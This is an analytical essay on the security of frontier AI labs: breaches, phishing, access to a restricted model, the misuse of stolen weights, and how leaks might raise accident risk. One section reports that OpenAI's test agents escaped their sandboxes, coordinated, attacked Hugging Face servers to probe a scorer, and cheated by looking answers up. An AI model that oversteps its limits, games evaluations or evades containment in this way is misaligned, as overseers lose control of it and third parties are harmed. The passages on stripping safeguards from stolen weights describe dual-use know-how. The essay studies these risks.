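### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

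Early in 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's latest technologies, and took details about the design of its AI systems. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they took the intruder for a private person who, as far as they knew, had no links to another state. The breach became public only in July 2024. This account comes from The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article that relies on two unnamed people.

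It is unclear whether leaked information helped the hacker get in. Vumetric's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it had identified and fixed the underlying problem. This may mean the problem was a technical weakness that an outsider could have found alone.

The intrusion could have supplied information for a later attack on staff. Posts on such a forum would tend to show who understands which technology and how colleagues address one another, so the hacker may have obtained useful details about people as well as technology. If the executives were right about who the hacker was, a state would have benefited only if the hacker had passed on or sold the material. No later attack on OpenAI's staff is known to be connected to the intrusion.

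After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said that the company gave a leak of other information as the reason, but that its real motive was political. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

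### Phishing at OpenAI

In May 2024 a source outside the company warned OpenAI that a group called SweetSpecter was sending spear-phishing emails to some of its employees, at both their work and personal addresses. OpenAI made this public on 9 October 2024. It suspected that the attackers were based in China. They posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached malware that could have taken screenshots and copied data from the employees' computers. OpenAI said its existing security controls had kept the emails from reaching the employees' work accounts (Fortune, 2024).

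The attackers could have devised the pretext from public information, since it is well known that some ChatGPT users have problems with it. Their choice of recipients may have depended on something less public. They wrote to only a small number of employees and had found personal addresses for some of them. They could have used a leaked staff list, old data breaches at other companies, or the employees' own web pages. Public evidence doesn't show which.

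The attackers may have chosen their targets well, but the emails to work addresses failed together because a common defence stopped them. That defence would presumably have stopped emails to other employees too. Personal accounts are a greater worry because a lab has much less control over their security.

### TA419 and the borrowed names

On 1 October 2026 the security firm Proofpoint described the best-documented recent campaign, by a group that it calls TA419 and believes to be working in China's interest. As far as anyone knows, the campaign didn't target lab staff. Stan (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that in February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. From July it used the names of Lynne Parker,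 a former senior White House technology official, and of a former State Department economist. These emails invited experts to join an AI policy panel that didn't exist, or to help with a Senate report on export controls. In later messages, the group sent malware or tried to trick the recipients into giving up their passwords.

Proofpoint knew of fewer than ten targets, who worked on AI policy, mostly at think tanks, universities and law firms. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Proofpoint took the choice of targets as a sign of interest in how the United States makes AI policy. Stan does not mention any successful theft.

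TA419 probably didn't need leaked information. The people it impersonated were well known, and a request for comments on the military use of AI is ordinary for a policy analyst. This weakens the argument that leaked details help attackers, because it shows that a patient attacker can write a plausible message from public sources alone. But the targets' work involves hearing from strangers. An engineer who never deals with outsiders might be more suspicious of a stranger than of an apparent colleague, and an attacker would need to know more about the inside of the lab to imitate a colleague well.

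The campaign could still matter to labs, because a policy expert's mailbox may contain correspondence with lab staff. An attacker who stole it would have a sample of how they write and a good excuse for contacting them. There is no public sign that TA419 did this.

China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. Proofpoint attributes the campaign to a group aligned with China, based on the malware, servers and targets involved. Such evidence can make an attribution likely, but it doesn't show who gave the orders, and a capable rival could imitate some of it.

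### A restricted model and a supplier's stolen data

A case from April 2026 comes closer to the full chain, though no state is known to have been involved and nobody attacked a lab's staff. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 40 companies. On the day it announced the model, a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report on how they did it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI.

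In this case, a detail as minor as how a company names its web addresses seems to have helped outsiders reach a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. It's hard to say how much it helped, because the contractor's access may have mattered more and the group might have guessed the address anyway. According to Bloomberg, the group kept using the model but not for cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Nothing suggests that the group obtained the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

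David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random group in an online chat could get in, China already had. He offered no direct evidence. He argued more persuasively that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, so some unauthorised use was nearly inevitable. A state would then have had many people to approach, and might not have needed leaked information to find one.

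No public case seems to show the whole chain, in which a leak about a lab's people or suppliers helps a state attack its staff and the state comes away with a valuable AI capability. The nearest cases each lack at least one part of it:

| Case | Did leaked internal information help? | Attack on lab staff? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Design details taken |
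| SweetSpecter, 2024 | Unknown, and not needed for the pretext | Yes | Emails to work accounts blocked |
| TA419, 2026 | Probably not | None known | No successful theft reported |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes, reportedly | No | Outsiders used the model |

This absence is only modest evidence that the chain is rare. OpenAI learned of the SweetSpecter emails from an outsider. In April 2026 Anthropic also learned only from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models, though it is unclear whether this was part of the Mythos story. If labs depend on such tips, they have probably missed some attacks. They also have reasons to keep quiet about the attacks they find, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the forum intrusion. A successful spy would copy a file and leave the original in place, giving nobody a reason to investigate.

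### Recruits from the intelligence services

Labs have started to prepare for spies as well as hackers. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it would search its offices for hidden devices, introduce several levels of clearance and limit which employees could open sensitive data, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security.

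By November 2026 the labs were also recruiting from the intelligence services. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that cites people familiar with the companies' plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Anthropic has hired from the American intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its staff. At Meta, most employees can't enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that it expected more such applications.

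Several of these measures address the problem in the invented example. Clearance levels make it harder for an intruder to get from one account to another that has the access they want, and closed offices make it harder for visitors and other staff to see who works together. But a spy can get past both by being hired into the right team, which is presumably why Anthropic wants people who know how to look for spies.

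Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to its model weights. Suppose the 20 people in the example could approve access and an attacker needed to control two of their accounts. The chance of success would fall from 64 to 26 per cent, even if the attacker knew all 20 names. This rule and Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its network do little to protect an idea.

### Defences at or just below SL3

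The companies don't claim that these defences would stop a determined state. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said in its report that its current protections are meant for cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, not for sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, which is a level on its own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. It added that no frontier developer could yet keep out those insiders or state attackers. Anthropic's admission about itself is credible because a company has little reason to invent a weakness of its own. Its claim about other labs deserves less weight, because it can't inspect their systems and would look better if they had the same problem.

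On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders but not leading state agencies. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

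Some support for the rating is on the record. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has researched how well the two labs protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who thinks that the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem needed cooperation between companies and governments. Together with Anthropic's August admission, these statements make the broad conclusion believable even without the unnamed sources. They don't establish exactly how far below SL3 either company is.

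RAND designed the rating to measure how well a lab protects its model weights, so it doesn't directly measure how well the lab protects its staff or what they know. It is still relevant, mainly because many of the same attackers and weaknesses are involved. A lab that can't keep a state out of a few guarded servers will probably find it even harder to protect 2,000 people with phones, families and personal email accounts.

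Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. As it buys computing power from more providers, it has more places to protect, and their security varies. It also thinks that restricting ordinary access to its models, including through defences against distillation, will make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. These measures would slow work on the models. Security specialists attribute the weak defences to cost, the wish to stay competitive and the government's limited involvement, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. A lab may therefore cut security when its lead shrinks. A leak that helps a rival catch up could make the next theft easier, even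 if it contains nothing about the lab's staff.

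## What a thief can do with a stolen model

To misuse the stolen weights of a frontier model, a thief must be able to run the model, get it to help with something harmful, and have a reason to do so. The theft adds to the harm only if the result is worse than what the thief could have done with a model that anyone can download.

### Safeguards that stay with the lab

A lab controls a released model largely through the servers that run it. It can close a suspicious user's account, search past requests for signs of an attack, and block dangerous requests with filters called classifiers. None of these measures works against a thief who runs a copy elsewhere. The lab can't withdraw the copy either, whereas Anthropic could still cut off the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview.

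In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Fable 5 is for the public, and its classifiers pass requests about hacking to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 goes only to vetted partners, without the relevant safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both products reports that Fable 5 does about as well on cyber tasks as the older model, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests such as writing programs that exploit software flaws. A thief who stole the public version's weights would therefore have the restricted version too.

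Labs also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a thief gets the results of that training along with the weights. But the training works by adjusting the weights, and anyone who has them can adjust them again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI also says that no current approach guarantees the safety of a model whose weights are public.

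### Hardware, operators and a purpose

A frontier model needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, contains 2.8 trillion learned numbers, according to Forkast (2026). If each takes half a byte, a common degree of compression, the file is 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need at least five to hold a model that size, and more to run it at a useful speed. A server with eight of these chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but cloud companies rent such servers by the hour.

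Once a thief has the hardware to run the model, each attack is cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85 at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. A thief wouldn't pay Anthropic's profit margin, but would probably run the model less efficiently.

To hack other computers, a model also needs software that lets it send them commands and keep track of what it has tried. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the risk increasingly comes from the model and this software together, and that testing models alone understates it. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, so it gains from alarm about hacking, but the spread of a program called ARTEX supports this claim.

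A Chinese engineer released ARTEX for free in the summer of 2026, saying that he meant it for authorised security tests. The program lets a language model carry out many stages of a break-in with little human help. It has no model of its own and works with many different ones. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an FBI warning that criminals and states were using it. The FBI said that people with minimal technical expertise could run complex attacks with ARTEX, and that some intruders had gone from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Skilled operators are still useful for choosing targets and recognising which stolen files matter, but a thief needs fewer of them than a few years ago.

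A state agency could do more with a stolen frontier model than other thieves could. It has the hardware to run the model and experienced hackers to use it, and it wants things it can't simply buy, such as another government's secrets or a way to shut down a power grid in a war. Its best hackers might not learn much from the model, but they would be able to attack many more targets at once.

Criminals who want money have little reason to use the best model if a cheap one works. The FBI found that attackers who used ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most popular because they were capable, cheap and apparently unrestricted when users described an attack as a security test. Criminals can also use closed models without stealing weights. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes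 a campaign, discovered by Amazon, in which attackers stole customers' access keys to AI services and used the models to hunt for more keys. The lab's safeguards still apply when someone uses a stolen key, so stealing weights would be worth the extra trouble mainly for attacks that the safeguards block and cheap models can't carry out.

An individual acting alone is unlikely to steal a frontier model, but could use one that a thief had published. Many people could afford to rent a server to run it for a day. Most of them would do nothing harmful, but the model would also be available to the few who want to hurt others and have no state or gang to restrain them.

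### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are computer networks built for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

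A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. A thief may therefore gain less by stealing a model before training ends, because that copy could be noticeably worse than the finished model.

The range was an easy target. AISI had built in a route for the attack, and the model started with access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The results don't show whether it could break in from outside or stay hidden.

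AISI has since removed one of these weaknesses in its hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve a range that AISI had spent five months building, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results better reflect what a thief could do than what an ordinary customer could.

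Zero Energy still had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The tests are therefore good evidence that a stolen frontier model would endanger poorly watched networks, but much weaker evidence that it would endanger a bank or an army with people on duty all night.

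### Chemical and biological weapons

The system card also says, about chemical and biological weapons, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with a basic technical education make known weapons. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up the work of a well-funded expert team.

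The strongest evidence on new weapons came from an exercise in protecting crops. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, the sample was small, and the time saved was estimated rather than measured against teams working without AI. A good plan can also fail in the laboratory. In Anthropic's chemical weapons tests, the model made arithmetic errors, and some of its plans looked plausible on paper but faced practical obstacles that it couldn't overcome.

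In this assessment, Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated state that tried hard could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It didn't believe such states were prioritizing this. In September 2026 Anthropic reached the same judgement about the next version, Mythos 5.1, which it thought still couldn't replace rare experts.

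### The Shadow Brokers and the NSA's tools

The closest precedent for the theft of an offensive AI capability is the loss of hacking tools that apparently belonged to the NSA, the American agency for electronic spying. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction some of them but couldn't get the price it wanted, according to the security firm mnemonic (2017). On 14 April 2017 the group published a large set for free, including EternalBlue, which broke into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. Packt's *Pandora's box busts open* says attackers used it to infect more than 200,000 machines within two weeks.

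WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 28 days after the release. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017) reports that it crippled hospitals, banks and other companies, and that Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, said it had "cost billions". The British health department later estimated that it cost the National Health Service £92 million.

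NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. In 2018 Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, a figure Bossert confirmed.

These estimates cover the total damage, and the leak is responsible for only part of it. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, so it would have done some harm without EternalBlue. North Korea and Russia had capable hackers who might have found another way in. Fortune (2017) reported in May that criminals were selling other tools from the same release, but that these seemed less damaging than WannaCry. Even so, the leak very likely made both attacks considerably worse.

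A stolen model could be harder to defend against than EternalBlue, which relied on a particular flaw. Microsoft said on the day of the release that it had already patched the flaws involved (Roberts, 2017, *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*). Many of the victims hadn't installed the patch. No single patch could protect people from a stolen model, because after one flaw is fixed, a thief could use the model to look for others.

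The comparison with EternalBlue exaggerates the danger in other respects. EternalBlue ran on ordinary computers, whereas a frontier model needs an expensive server. The Shadow Brokers published their tools, but a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, and its attacks might be more selective. Defenders also have a better chance against a stolen model, since the lab still has a copy and can let them use it to find and fix flaws.

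### The Llama and Mistral leaks

The two model leaks that RAND counted had much milder consequences than the NSA leak. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous online forum. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the risk of spam, fraud, malware and harassment.

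The most visible result of the leak was a burst of experiments. Within weeks, hobbyists had run a small version of the model on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had trained one to follow instructions for less than $600. In July 2023 Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which suggests it did not consider the leak a disaster.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He didn't demand its removal and suggested that the uploader might credit the company. Mistral's leak, and apparently Meta's too, came from someone outside the company with authorized access. Better checks on a lab's own staff would not have prevented such leaks.

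No known major attack depended on either model. Some harm may have gone unnoticed, because a fraudulent email written with a leaked model shows little sign of which model wrote it. But the leaks probably did little harm mainly because the models couldn't do much. AISI says that even in 2024 the best models could barely complete cyber tasks meant for beginners. These leaks are therefore poor evidence of what would happen if someone published the weights of Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

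### The four to seven months before open models catch up

Instead of stealing a powerful model without safeguards, someone can also wait for an open model to catch up. In its July 2026 study, AISI compared two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. On tests of individual hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warns that the lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

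Kimi K3 reached one milestone faster, finishing "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, according to a joint assessment by CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart. Its developer released it in July, little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, Kimi K3 completed only 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never gained the most serious kind of control, while the leading models gained it on about 20.

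A less reliable model may be good enough if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that one model succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 60 per cent. Both will almost certainly get into an unmonitored network eventually. But if each failed attempt carries an even chance that defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good, the better model gets in 75 per cent of the time and the weaker one 18 per cent. This suggests that a stolen frontier model would have its greatest advantage over open ones against monitored networks, where the ranges provide the least evidence.

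Attackers can do a great deal of harm in four months. WannaCry and NotPetya both came within eleven weeks of the leak. ARTEX spread almost as quickly. By mid-November 2026, a few months after its release, the FBI had linked it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which hackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people. Attackers also reportedly used ARTEX in an attack that the European Commission detected on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days. In late November the Canadian and British governments disclosed attacks that also seemed to involve AI, according to *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (WXXI News, 2026).

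But nobody seems to have needed stolen weights for any of this. As far as the FBI could tell, attackers mostly used ARTEX with cheap Chinese models that were already available. Stopping every theft from a frontier lab would probably not have prevented the wave of attacks, so the objection is strong for ordinary crime against poorly defended targets.

It is weaker for a state that wants to get into well-protected networks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, they will be able to solve something like Zero Energy between January and April 2027. Until then, a state that had stolen Astra's weights at release could have used them against targets that open models couldn't break into. Defenders would still have been fixing the flaws that such models can find, so the theft would have taken away the time that AISI says the lag gives them to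 prepare.

Some of the harm would outlast the lag. A government can't recover secrets that a spy has read, and an intruder who has hidden a second way into a network may still have access after the owner fixes the first flaw. As with a leaked method, a theft before the model's release would give the thief more time. Until the release, most defenders would have no access to the model and might not know it exists.

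## How a leak could help a careless lab build a system it cannot control

A developer that means no harm can still cause it if leaked information helps it build an AI system that it can't control. The main worry is an unaligned system, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies this danger, compares the problem to human evolution in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want things that only tended to accompany passing on genes, and they invented contraception. A lab that trains a model by trial and error might likewise build a capable system without understanding it, and the system's aims might differ from the ones the lab rewarded.

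The argument that a leak could lead to an accident has four premises. First, the lab that receives the secret is less careful than the lab that lost it. Second, the leak gives the receiving lab capability without the accompanying safety work. Third, the receiving lab therefore reaches a dangerous level of capability sooner than it otherwise would. Fourth, safety methods are not ready by then. The argument is strongest when all four premises hold, but a leak to an equally careful lab could still add some risk, because one more lab would be in a position to have an accident.

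### Who receives the secret

A lab that knowingly uses stolen secrets has shown that it will break rules to move faster, so it may well cut corners on safety too. Ladish and Heim had such incautious developers in mind. But when a secret leaks through a job change, it often goes to a company much like the one it left, and that company may not know the idea came from a competitor.

It is also hard to say which labs are careful. OpenAI employs many safety researchers and tests its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. It would count as careful compared with most developers, but in July 2026 it lost control of hundreds of its own AI agents.

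### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents, meaning each model could operate a computer and work on a long task without human direction. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the most the models could do.

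Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Stuck agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, then found a way through it to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

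Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI says a main cause was that the agents cheated by looking up solutions online. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks they attacked mostly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's scorer would not have rejected it, so the attack could not have improved their results. A few agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical.

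OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents first left notes for one another in May, during training, and a team at the company noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of hacking ability, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing. It did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

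The company had a monitoring system that might have prevented the attack, but had not switched it on for these tests. It says the system, which monitors the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. So a lab can be careful in one department and careless in another, and it may be misleading to classify whole companies as careful or careless.

A developer with fewer resources than OpenAI would probably have done worse. It might have had no monitoring system to switch on and no security team to investigate, and it might not have invited outsiders to study what went wrong. It is therefore plausible that a lab receiving leaked information would be less careful than the lab it came from, though the difference is one of degree. But if a lab like OpenAI can lose control of its agents, a leak to an equally careful lab could still be dangerous.

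Independent evidence supports only part of this account. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they say those agents were often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings or whether its remedies would work. Only OpenAI's word supports the claim that monitoring would have caught the agents in this account in time.

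### What a leak leaves behind

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into computer infrastructure during the same kind of test. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A thief who took only the weights would not get that protection, and neither would a lab that heard only about a training method. This supports the premise that leaks transfer capability without safety work, although the figure is OpenAI's own and covers only one kind of misbehaviour. The recipient could also write its own instructions with fairly little effort, if it knew that it needed them.

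A leak can also pass on faults that the first lab later corrects. OpenAI found that a training run behind the main model involved in the attack had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. A lab that copied the run from notes leaked in June would have copied that problem too, without the changes OpenAI made in August.

These examples rest on the assumption that safety work is separate from the secret. Soares used two analogies from mathematics to explain why that may be wrong. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so that errors can't build up unnoticed. It doesn't make any calculation faster, and a safety method of that kind would be harmless to share. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers drew on it to invent systems that can. Soares thought it very difficult to predict which of the two an idea about alignment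 would resemble.

### Human feedback makes models useful and better behaved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback served both purposes almost from the start. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind presented it as a way to teach a system goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements of which of two video clips looked better.

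Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred answers from one of the new models to those from an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. The new models also made up facts about half as often on some tasks, and produced about a quarter less toxic text when asked to be respectful. When asked for toxic text, however, they wrote more of it than the ordinary model, presumably because they were better at following instructions.

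Suppose such a method is still secret when it leaks to a careless lab. The risk of an accident is the chance that the lab builds a dangerous system, multiplied by the chance that the system then causes an accident. If those chances are 40 and 10 per cent, the risk is 4 per cent. The method might cut the chance that the system causes an accident from 10 to 6 per cent, but also give the lab a product that attracts customers and investors. If this raises the chance that the lab builds the system to 80 per cent, the risk rises to 4.8 per cent. If it raises that chance only to 50 per cent, the risk falls to 3 per cent. If the lab was certain to build the system anyway, the method would reduce the risk.

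The result depends on whether the method makes very capable systems safer. People can reward only what they can judge, so a system that merely looks well behaved may earn the same reward as one that is. This causes trouble even with ordinary chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot excessively flattering, a flaw caused partly by training on users' thumbs-up ratings. If human feedback does little to control more dangerous systems, a careless lab would get the commercial benefit but little protection.

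Christiano argued in 2023 that the method had done more good than harm, partly because companies could have got nearly the same commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers. He helped invent the method, so he is not a neutral judge, but his reasoning also applies to leaks. A leak probably lowers the risk of an accident slightly if the lab that receives it already has a saleable product, because that lab would have gone ahead anyway, but probably raises the risk if the lab can't yet make anything people want to use.

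### Three months earlier

A very good leaked method might let a lab with the chips to use it reach the dangerous level a few months sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some insights may lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities, which would matter more to a weak lab than a general gain in efficiency. Other labs may soon reach the same level without any leak. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face.

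How much a few months matter depends on what safety researchers would have achieved in that time. Suppose a careless lab would build a dangerous system in 24 months, and a leak shortens this to 21. Suppose also that adequate safety methods are equally likely to become ready at any time in the next 60 months. The chance that they become ready in the three months lost to the leak is 3/60, or 5 per cent. If the lab has a 20 per cent chance of an accident without the methods and a 2 per cent chance with them, the leak adds 0.05 × 18, or 0.9 percentage points, to the risk. This increase is small, but it would be worth preventing if the accident could kill millions of people.

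This calculation assumes that the lab would use the safety methods once they existed. A lab that ignored them would run the same 20 per cent risk without the leak, only three months later. A leak therefore does the most damage if the lab is careless enough to go ahead without adequate methods but would have used them if somebody else had finished them in time. The July incident suggests that even a leading lab can fail to use the methods it has, since OpenAI already had a monitoring system and didn't use it where it was needed.

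The lost months could also matter to governments. In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, Malo Bourgon writes that researchers are very unlikely to solve alignment fast enough to prevent human extinction. He wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until, among other things, "malicious or incautious actors" can't obtain such systems. If he is right, safety methods are very unlikely to be ready in time even without the leak. A careless lab that builds such a system three months sooner would leave governments three months less to stop it.

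### Five labs or ten

A leaked secret may reach several labs, and each one adds to the chance of a disaster. If each of n labs independently runs a 2 per cent risk of a disaster, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 9.6 per cent for five labs and 18.3 per cent for ten.

One very careless lab can add as much risk as several careful ones. If five labs each have an independent 2 per cent risk of building a system they cannot control, the risk that at least one of them does so is 9.6 per cent. If a leak adds a sixth lab with the same 2 per cent risk, the total rises to 11.4 per cent. If the sixth lab has a 10 per cent risk, the total rises to 18.6 per cent, slightly more than for ten labs at 2 per cent each.

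The formula is wrong if the labs' risks have a common cause, and they probably do. For example, the agents at OpenAI were reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, and OpenAI says this occurs in all current frontier language models. Leaks add more common causes, because a lab that copies a leaked method also copies its hidden flaws.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the methods every lab uses have such a flaw. If they do, each lab has a 20 per cent risk of a disaster, and if they don't, it has none. Each lab's overall risk is still 2 per cent, but the total grows much more slowly:

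| Number of labs | Independent risks | Risks that depend on a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 9.9% |

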